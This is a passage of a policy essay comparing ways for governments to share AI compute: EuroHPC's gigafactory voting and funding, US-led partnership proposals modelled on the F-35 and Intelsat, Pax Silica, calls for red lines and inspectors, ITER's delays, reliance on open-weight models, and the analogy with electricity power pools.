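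Votes are more concentrated than computing time. When EuroHPC's board makes decisions about the site's public governance body, the EU has 50 per cent of the votes and the three states have roughly 29, 15 and 6 per cent. A proposal needs 75 per cent to pass, so the state that contributes most can block it with a tenth of the machine's time, while the two smaller states cannot block it even together.

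The time shares in the table assume that governments pay towards the equipment. With a guaranteed purchase, the amount of time a member gets depends on the price. Over five years, 17 per cent of this site's capacity would be about 745 million chip-hours. The EU's €680 million would buy that much only at €0.91 per chip-hour. At €3 it would buy 227 million chip-hours, or about 5 per cent of the machine. A commercial price would normally include electricity, staff and profit, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the price agreed in the contract could matter more to a member than the 17 per cent limit.

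### Lending time without credit

States can give EuroHPC some of their own time on a supercomputer or gigafactory, which EuroHPC adds to the EU's share and uses mainly for start-ups and small companies. States can also lend time on machines they bought without EuroHPC's help. If such a machine performs at least as well as one of EuroHPC's, its government can ask for a seal of recognition, and EuroHPC must then link the machine to its network. This is federation in the fullest sense, since the state keeps the machine and chooses how much time to share.

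However, that time does not count toward states' contributions to EuroHPC. If the state with a tenth of the example site lent a fifth of its share, it would give away 17.5 million chip-hours a year, worth about €53 million at €3 per chip-hour.

The rule probably exists to stop governments from meeting their obligations with computing hours that nobody wants and that they have valued themselves. But EuroHPC avoids this problem when it weighs votes on a particular supercomputer, where it counts contributions in kind if an independent expert has certified them beforehand. It could presumably do the same for lent time.

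In a loose power pool, a country with spare electricity sells it. Neither EuroHPC regulation creates a market where Finland, for example, could sell surplus computing time to Portugal or trade it for time next winter. States that host a machine together can divide its time as they like, but any other sharing depends on the EU's portion of the time and on states' generosity. I expect states to lend little time under these rules once their own researchers and companies can fill the machines.

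Lending is more natural where the borrower has little to trade. Switzerland's foreign ministry and the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at Davos in January 2024 to help researchers in countries with few supercomputers use machines elsewhere. This arrangement is closer to aid than to a power pool. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU can include outsiders on more equal terms by signing cooperation agreements that let companies from a non-EU country join gigafactory consortia and use the sites.

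### The July 2026 call

Early interest in gigafactories looked strong, but expressing it required no financial commitment. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* reports 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, by June 2025. The formal call for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for them to be operating. The Blueprint team had expected five by 2027.

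The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories had a headline figure of about €30 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, roughly €10 billion would come from the EU and its states, which hope to attract the other €20 billion from private investors. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the whole €10 billion as money on offer, but much less of it was firm. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the EU had committed €1 billion from its current budget, which runs to 2027, and that states had to at least match it. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the next budget, which the EU has not yet adopted.

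If the states match only the €1 billion, about €2 billion of the €30 billion has firm public backing. The full €5 billion of EU money would come to about €710 million a site, close to the €680 million in the example. But Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* (2026) reported that Lot 1 of EuroHPC's two-lot call covers up to four sites, with at most €100 million of EU money each in the first phase. At a 17 per cent share, €100 million supports only about €590 million of equipment. Bidders would have to start small or rely much more on private money than the percentages suggest.

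On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC had extended its original tender deadline of 12 November to 3 December because no offers had arrived. The lack of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies bidding for large contracts often wait until the last few days. The next delay was more revealing because it concerned the states' funding. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), on 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The 2026 regulation had required those commitments before the call opened.

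Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and any bids now go to evaluation. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* gave early 2027 for award decisions, but it predates the extensions. It is too early to know whether the guarantee will be enough to attract the private €20 billion. So far the difficulty has been getting governments to pay on time, even for sites on their own territory.

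### Cloud companies as anchor customers

The July call offers guaranteed purchases rather than equipment grants. Private investors have to finance construction, but governments commit to buying some of the output. Developers of private power stations often borrow against similar long-term purchase contracts. Such a contract is useful only if the buyer takes enough of the output, and here governments would buy a minority of it, so bidders have to show, with letters of intent or contracts, that they can find other customers.

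Open Future objects that EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allow hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to act as anchor customers, whose large early contracts make a project viable. These companies can keep control over the services they provide to their own users, and those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the gigafactory. The EU could end up supporting sites whose main customers are the American companies it wants to depend on less. Open Future notes that European data-centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because contracts with them pay back the investment faster.

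The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, had raised a related worry before the call. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter to EuroHPC's board, it urged strict application of the limits on non-EU members of the consortia. Those limits would not settle Open Future's objection, because a cloud company can rent most of a site without joining the consortium that owns it.

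In the €4 billion example, governments would hold at most 34 per cent of the time, and a single cloud company could in principle rent most of the other 66. The public governance body could refuse a deal that threatened the EU's interests, but the consortium might then lack the income to stay open, and governments would have to replace the customer or risk losing the site. Bidders also have to present a plan with deadlines for moving to a broader range of European customers. I think Open Future is right to worry, but European governments would still be better placed with a site in Europe that had American tenants than with no site, because they would have their reserved time and some capacity might become available to others as the cloud contracts ended.

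Open Future also questions the programme's demand forecast. The EU assumes that European companies, researchers and public services will want computing in very large central sites. If they instead need smaller models running close to their users, the cloud companies may be the only customers large enough to fill the gigafactories.

The sites will also depend on American chips, as the Blueprint's partnership would. To follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent, which are not supply contracts, with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware.

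## The case for a partnership led by one state

Other proposals start from this dependence on American chips and put the United States in charge. Their supporters argue that shared compute will work only if one capable state leads and its allies join on terms that reflect their contributions. They believe the strongest member would refuse an equal vote, and that a coalition without it would be too weak to matter. Dominant members are also common in shared electricity systems. South Africa dominates SAPP, and Russia controlled the grid that the Baltic states eventually left.

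### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build very large clusters and train frontier models on them. The eventual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks as well as people. Likely members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European states, such as France and the Netherlands.

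Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million in 2024 and expected the cost to reach $10–100 billion within a decade. The cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. A run of 10^29 operations, possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield thought even the largest companies would be "betting the company" on such a run.

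According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. The United States therefore needs its allies' money less than Belfield assumed.

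Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Britain, Canada, Australia and several European countries. Partners belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they pay and affect how much technology they receive, which contracts their firms can bid for and when they get aircraft. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

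The partnership would start with a pilot. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so members would commit in advance to buying the next. They would build a cluster, train one model under strict safety testing, and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. Private developers would join later to get the newest chips, which chipmakers would sell to the partnership first or exclusively. Members could use the finished model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of its weights under inspection.

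Belfield rejects consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contribution because each could cause deadlock or let other members outvote the United States. Instead, the United States would make the decisions and consult the other members. The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security. Allies could rely on the agreements they negotiated before joining, raise objections and withdraw.

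Even so, Belfield thinks the other members' presence would restrain the leader. The partnership would have to tell its members when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. That would make a secret run harder, which might leave a rival government less afraid of a surprise attack. In Belfield's own judgement, the allied project does better than a private or purely American one on legitimacy, safety and the risks of racing, war and misuse, but comes second on security and last on feasibility.

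Some allies would gain much more leverage than others from threatening to withdraw. The partnership would need new chips for each generation of cluster, so Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced ones, could threaten to stop supplying them. The Netherlands could make a similar threat, because TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. An ally that contributed money and researchers would lose most of its leverage once it had handed them over. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

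### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield pairs the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signing the agreement might be a condition of joining the partnership. States could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a chip registry and random audits. Later chips might be designed so that a large training run could not start until every party had approved it cryptographically, which would give each party a veto.

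Every country gains if all of them follow common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore the standards while the others comply. A leading state can give the others a reason to comply by making chips, access to models or a share of AI profits conditional on taking part. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) call this kind of exchange a "Grand Bargain" in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. A country that expects a reliable share of the benefits also has less reason to race for them itself.

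The bargain could backfire if shared technology narrowed the gap enough to tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The leading state might also require recipients to use only its cloud companies or to build no competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could withdraw the benefits once recipients relied on them, leaving those states more vulnerable than before.

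### The Compute Coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want American leadership without a joint facility. Their coalition would be "a loose network of partners" with no formal structure, and its members would not have to agree on every part of AI policy. Companies would own most of the data centres. In power-pool terms, this is a loose pool, while Belfield's partnership is a tight one whose largest member runs the control room.

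They argue that even the United States cannot build enough by itself. They cite estimates that AI data centres worldwide will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, and that the American grid added only about 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. Local opposition is growing, and some foreign customers need computing close to home. The Gulf states build quickly, but Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Democratic allies could fill many of the gaps:

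| Contribution | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Power and sites | Canada (hydro), northern Europe (wind, hydro and a cool climate), Australia (solar) |
| Chipmaking equipment | Japan, the Netherlands, the United States |
| Advanced chip factories | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States |
| Leading AI research institutions | Britain, Canada, the United States |
| Critical minerals | Australia, Canada, the United States |
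| Manufacturing skill | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Capital | The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Norway's sovereign wealth fund |

An ally without any of these advantages could still offer speed. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs it $543 million, more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. American projects take about 24 months to start operating. If they took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth among the ten countries in the model, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The researchers acknowledge that the model rests on debatable assumptions about chip prices and usage, so the ordering is more informative than the dollar figures.

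Coalition members would fast-track one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests and adopt common standards for transparency, outside testing and incident reports. They might also agree on how to tax AI agents. Exporters of advanced chips could favour members, as the Biden administration's tiered export rule did, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather negotiate such a system with allies than impose it. They think the exact form of wider AI rules is still unclear and warn countries against committing too early. They offer no rule for dividing compute in a shortage, so that would be left to the companies' contracts.

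### Intelsat and votes weighted by use

Neither plan gives allies a formal vote. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts forward Intelsat as a precedent that gave them one. Intelsat was the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. They negotiated it in only two years, partly because they signed interim terms and postponed the hardest questions.

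Members invested money and paid for the satellite time they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technical data and the right to own their ground stations. Votes depended on each member's estimated use, based on international telephone traffic. Some long domestic calls also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought. As other countries joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17 per cent in total. That kept the American share at 50.5 per cent or above. (The two figures do not quite fit together, because 60.1 per cent reduced by 17 per cent is 49.9. A starting share of about 61 per cent would give the majority that the founders intended.)

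The United States could block any decision, but to pass one on fourteen important matters it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Europe could delay those decisions but could not stop them if Canada, Japan and Australia voted with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

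Permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, so other members could now outvote it. COMSAT, the American company that had run the network, gradually handed management to Intelsat, finishing in 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat lost business to these systems and to fibre-optic cables, and was privatised in 2001.

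Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI in a tentative sketch with a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would be left out at first to make Chinese membership more likely.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, from 1973 | AI proposal |
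|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Use | Use | Investment |
| US share | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat, after a transition | One or more AI companies under contract |

The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent without having to join, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing the values it is trained to follow would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

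The second condition is essential because without it the allies could have no veto. Companies would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions alone unless the second condition required it to get the support of five other founders. The draft treaty does not include that condition.

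The timing of the renegotiation is another weakness. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. The AI treaty would set permanent terms up to five years after AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If AI speeds up AI research, the American lead might be at its largest by then. Forethought notes that the United States would have less reason to give up future influence if it expected its dominance to grow. However, the United States now depends on its allies for chips, which gives them an advantage they lacked in 1964.

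### The price of membership

Under the AI version of Intelsat, members could buy frontier chips, share the profits and vote. They would need permission for any training run above 10^27 operations, so they would give up an independent frontier programme. They would also share the cost of training, and Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invested in proportion to their ownership, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion for that run, an average of about $19 billion each. EuroHPC has postponed a gigafactory deadline because European governments had not finished committing far smaller sums.

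In Belfield's partnership, allies would gain access to models and American security expertise, but no vote on how anyone used the models. Members of the Carnegie coalition would give up the least. They would keep their own sites and tax revenue, adopt some common rules, and host machines owned mostly by foreign companies.

All three groups of researchers answer the objection that allies would become dependent. Belfield argues that allies control scarce resources and could use them to build a rival project if Washington tried to exclude them. The project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. Belfield calls this a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

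Phillips-Robins and colleagues call worries about American reliability "understandable" but consider American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. That gives allies a reason to accept dependence but does little to reduce it. Their better argument is that a country hosting data centres can tax and inspect them, and that a host with even a few per cent of the world's compute could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off. But they concede that a host does not control the models on its soil, and that a local copy falls behind without the developer's updates.

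Forethought's researchers propose physical safeguards instead. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Of the three answers, only this one would still protect an ally after the United States had the model. It is also the hardest for Washington to accept, because it would have to let other governments shut down data centres on American territory.

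### What Washington is offering

The American government is building Pax Silica, which is closer to the Carnegie coalition than to a shared facility. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes it as a US-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined in June 2026. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which Washington makes separate agreements with partners based on what each does best. That gives small members less chance to bargain together the way the Europeans did over Intelsat.

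The conditions also differ from those the researchers had in mind. Belfield would offer chips to countries that regulate frontier AI strictly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration that favours growth over strict regulation. In August, Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported that under a draft American letter, 35 signatories could not also join China's rival framework. Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the penalty would be exclusion from the American coalition.

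In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed another declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

Washington has turned to AI companies for the safety of frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An ally that wanted a say over American frontier models would have to negotiate for it separately.

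## The case against sharing compute at all

Neither Pax Silica nor the White House Accord involves a shared computer, and many researchers and campaigners think other governments should do without one too. Some would rather put the political effort into international limits on AI and inspectors to check compliance. Others expect a joint project to arrive late and be outspent, or think countries can buy or download AI that is good enough.

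### Limits and inspectors first

Some AI safety campaigners see a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. They would prefer an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites.

Their argument assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, or even months, and that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, made a similar assumption about timing when it sought funds for its own treaty campaign, citing forecasts that dangerous capabilities would start to emerge in the next few years.

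If both are true, a shared laboratory would do little good. If it only studied safety, it could not make any company use its results, and if it trained its own models, it would be another competitor, probably two or three generations behind. Merging the leading companies into one project during a general pause would help more, but these campaigners doubt that the companies' chief executives would accept it.

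They therefore want governments to agree first on red lines, things no AI developer may do, and then to create an agency that checks compliance. Experts could settle the technical thresholds during this process. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold, and set up its AI Office afterwards. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, added controls in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and tightened them later. The nuclear precedent fits this sequence less well, because the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

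More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have backed *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a call for red lines that campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to go further and halt the research. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* argues that an international centre would be no better than separate organisations at aligning a superintelligence, that is, at making it reliably do what people intend. Putting the research in one place would make it easier to shut down, but the people in charge would still have to choose to do so.

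Governments have begun to move in this direction. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, headed by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. They also proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

Britain followed on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

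- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Countries can cooperate on AI testing and standards without sharing a machine. Britain is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The announcement mentions no penalty for countries or companies that refuse to take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the participation of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement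 on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, so if the talks stall, its domestic rules may stall too.

Advocates of shared compute reply that states can do both. Belfield proposed an international inspection agency alongside the allied partnership, and the MAGIC proposal combined one facility with a ban on dangerous work elsewhere. These plans show that the two ideas are compatible, but neither specifies which should come first. If the danger is only a few years away, ministers would probably be wrong to spend two of those years negotiating where to put a data centre.

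Advocates have a better reply, which is that inspectors need computing power. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. Komaitis proposes building expertise in many places and connecting it, much as separate bodies manage the internet's technical standards and its addresses. Such centres would need researchers and computing power, which supports a modest shared laboratory for testing and safety research but does little to justify a joint frontier lab.

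The IAEA also shows how little inspectors can do by themselves. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) cautions that the model has limitations. North Korea, for example, expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can report a violation but must rely on states to punish it, so an AI agency would depend on the same political will that the campaigners say is scarce.

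### Late and outspent

A second group of sceptics doubts that a joint project could keep up. They can point to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The project dates to 1985. According to TechSpot, the original plan was to start the reactor in 2020 at a cost of around $5 billion. By 2024 the cost had passed $22 billion, and managers were proposing to spend another $5 billion. These totals are rough. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* notes that the true cost is hard to calculate because members contribute many of the parts in kind.

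The managers also published a new schedule in 2024:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief test | 2034, the start of 27 months of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant | 2035 | 2039 |

Three to four years is a fairer measure of this delay than the decade reported in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, which compared the two dates in the first row. ITER (2024) explained that the 2025 test would have had little scientific value, and that the machine will be more complete when it starts in 2034. The delay also came on top of earlier ones.

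Joint ownership explains only some of ITER's delays. An April 2025 presentation, *IBF2025 ITER BASELINE*, lists late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. The pandemic and the French nuclear regulator could have delayed a purely French reactor as well. Late and faulty parts have more to do with sharing, because a project that receives components from its members cannot easily switch to a better supplier. Fusion reactors are also much harder to build than data centres, which companies put up routinely.

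A delay that is tolerable for a physics experiment could ruin an AI project. If chip sales kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, a cluster that opened three years late with its original chips would be about one-sixteenth as large, relative to the market, as its planners intended.

The sceptics also expect trouble from *juste retour*, or "fair return", the principle that each state should receive contracts in proportion to what it pays. The European Space Agency works this way. Governments like the rule because they can show voters that the money was spent at home, but it can lead to a country getting work because it is owed contracts, even if a firm elsewhere would do it better.

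The rule would be particularly awkward for AI compute. In the Centre for Future Generations' budget, €13 billion of the €31.5 billion would buy Nvidia chips, which no member state makes. Governments that wanted their money back would have to compete over the buildings, staff and power, and therefore over the location. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that EU members are already competing over who hosts the computing, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. The Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and opened the tender 17 months later.

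The entire €30 billion programme would cover less than three weeks of the $700 billion or more that Brookings expects five American companies to spend in 2026.

The most ambitious reply is *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written by a former sceptic. According to the paper, a group of democracies would need to spend about $500 billion over four years to catch up, including $275–300 billion for some 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders.

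To avoid slow decisions, Leicht would run the project like a private company, with leaders chosen for their research record and their ability to build large organisations. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company, but officials would stay out of the technical work. The public would own the lab at first, on the model of Airbus, and could sell part of it later. Members that pulled out early would lose their investment.

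Leicht's design is a reasonable answer to slow management, but it doesn't get rid of *juste retour*. Leicht expects to add host countries because "some treasuries will want the investment to be local". No one has offered the money either, and the $500 billion is more than 40 times what the EU and its states say they will put into gigafactories. Leicht says some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the project would never work.

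Advocates can also point to CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* credits its success to the autonomy, longevity and trust that its founders gave it. But CERN never had to compete with five companies building bigger colliders. One co-author of the "CERN for AI" proposal, in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, says they have "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier. The sceptics have the stronger argument on frontier models, but it is much weaker against a safety laboratory, which doesn't have to outspend anyone.

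### Buying, downloading or backing a national company

Leicht's earlier *Import Imperatives* made a strong case for buying. It argued that countries outside the United States and China need frontier AI but cannot realistically build it. Leicht considered subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access a poor basis for a national supply, because the seller can change the terms, and recommended that governments instead negotiate framework agreements with the developers, covering their own use and setting conditions for private companies.

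These agreements would need to address several risks. A supplier might raise prices or offer a weaker model, so customers need to be able to switch. It might cut exports when computing power ran short, so a country should buy from suppliers in several places and keep some capacity at home. The exporting state might also cut off access, as Russia has done with gas. Leicht thought no country could fully protect itself against that at a bearable cost, but that a country could keep secure sites for national security work and an allied company's model as a fallback.

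In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. A framework agreement could make non-firm supply closer to firm on the company's side, but the company cannot promise that its government will let it deliver.

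Open-weight models avoid that problem, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. They are not far behind the closed ones:

| Comparison with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, an American model, on the same date | 177 days |
| Length of task that open models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks, for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

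The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. Mozilla calculated the third in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the fourth is the Epoch AI figure mentioned earlier, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Raschka's measure, a government that refused to use Chinese models would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

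Open models also help countries that never use them. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Silicon Continent, May 2026) argues that cheap open models limit what the frontier companies can charge, so customers get most of the benefit without owning a laboratory. It compares the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (Wired-Gov, 2026) adds that near-frontier models are enough for most uses, from manufacturing to shipping.

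Backing a national company is the weakest of these alternatives. Noetra, a Japanese venture, plans to train robotics models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its access to hardware. Brookings makes a similar point about Mistral, which relies on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money. Leicht worries that governments protect these companies by making officials and businesses use worse products, and that a failing company can take years to admit that it is failing. Backing one makes more sense if the government treats it as a fallback and lets everyone keep buying from abroad.

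Advocates of a joint facility rely on the Blueprint's warnings that foreign suppliers can cut countries off and that open models may stop being available. The June cut-off strengthens the first warning. The second is still a forecast, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

These replies show that a country needs some protection, but a joint frontier lab is an expensive way to get it. If the lab's models were nine months behind the leaders, they would be further behind than the free open models. The lab would be useful mainly if open releases stopped, and a government can prepare for that more cheaply by keeping copies of the best open models and enough chips to run them. But a year after the last release, those copies would be 15 to 18 months behind the leaders, and the country would then want a laboratory that could develop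 newer models.

A less drastic response to the cut-off, which guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set*, is for these countries to first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access. Leicht's plan would need a similar level of political commitment and hundreds of billions of dollars.

Open weights also change the case for a shared safety laboratory, because its researchers could study the internals of a model three to six months behind the frontier without asking a company's permission or paying to train one.

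## How far electricity resembles AI compute

Governments that want to share computing, even for a modest safety laboratory, will need rules for dividing a machine's capacity among members. Power pools have decades of experience with similar rules, but that experience is useful only where computing behaves like electricity.

The comparison is an old one. Foster and Kesselman (1998), in *Computational Grids*, proposed linking computers owned by different institutions so that users could draw on them the way they draw power from a grid. They thought computing was roughly where electricity had been around 1910, when users had to run their own generators. Several features of power grids seemed relevant to them:

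- Connected regions can share reserves and trade surplus power.
- Many organisations own the equipment, and customers differ in how much certainty they want and will pay for.
- Grids depended on political and regulatory change as much as on engineering.
- A change in one place can have effects a long way off, so operators need elaborate monitoring and control.

*Cloud Computing and Electricity*, a 2010 article about renting computers over the internet, found the comparison between cloud computing and electricity weak on the pace of innovation, security and how easily customers can switch suppliers. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposed public AI utilities modelled on smart grids, with prices that help shape demand.

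None of these works deals with power pools between countries, so applying the record of SAPP or the Nordic market to a multinational AI facility is an inference. No published study appears to have tested it.

### What members save by pooling

Power systems save money by pooling because their demand peaks at different times. Suppose two systems each peak at 1,000 megawatts, but at different hours, and their highest combined demand is 1,700. Leaving reserves aside, they need 2,000 megawatts of generating capacity if they operate separately and 1,700 if they pool. Engineers call the ratio of these two figures, here 1.18, the diversity factor.

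Sharing can save much more in computing than in electricity. Suppose three countries each need 30,000 H100-class chips for four months a year, enough for a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations. Separately, they would own 90,000 chips and leave them idle two thirds of the time. By taking turns, they could share 30,000, a diversity factor of 3. At the chip price in the Centre for Future Generations' budget, they would save about €2 billion. But if all three want to start in January, the last one has to wait eight months.

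Splitting the machine would not help. With 10,000 chips each, all three would finish in December. If they took turns, they would finish in April, August and December, so two would be better off and the third no worse.

The partners could also buy all 90,000 chips and share them. If a job ran three times as fast on three times as many chips, each run would take about 40 days, and the three would finish after roughly 40, 80 and 120 days. No partner would finish later than on its own machine, and the chips would be free for other work for the rest of the year. Power pools have no real equivalent, since a household gains nothing from receiving a month's electricity in a day.

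Demand for inference peaks during the users' day, so countries in different time zones could also gain by lending each other chips overnight. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* points out that sending data through fibre is far cheaper than sending electricity through wires, so a compute pool could cover a much wider area than a power pool. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through fibre, a delay that a chatbot user would hardly notice but a surgeon operating remotely might.

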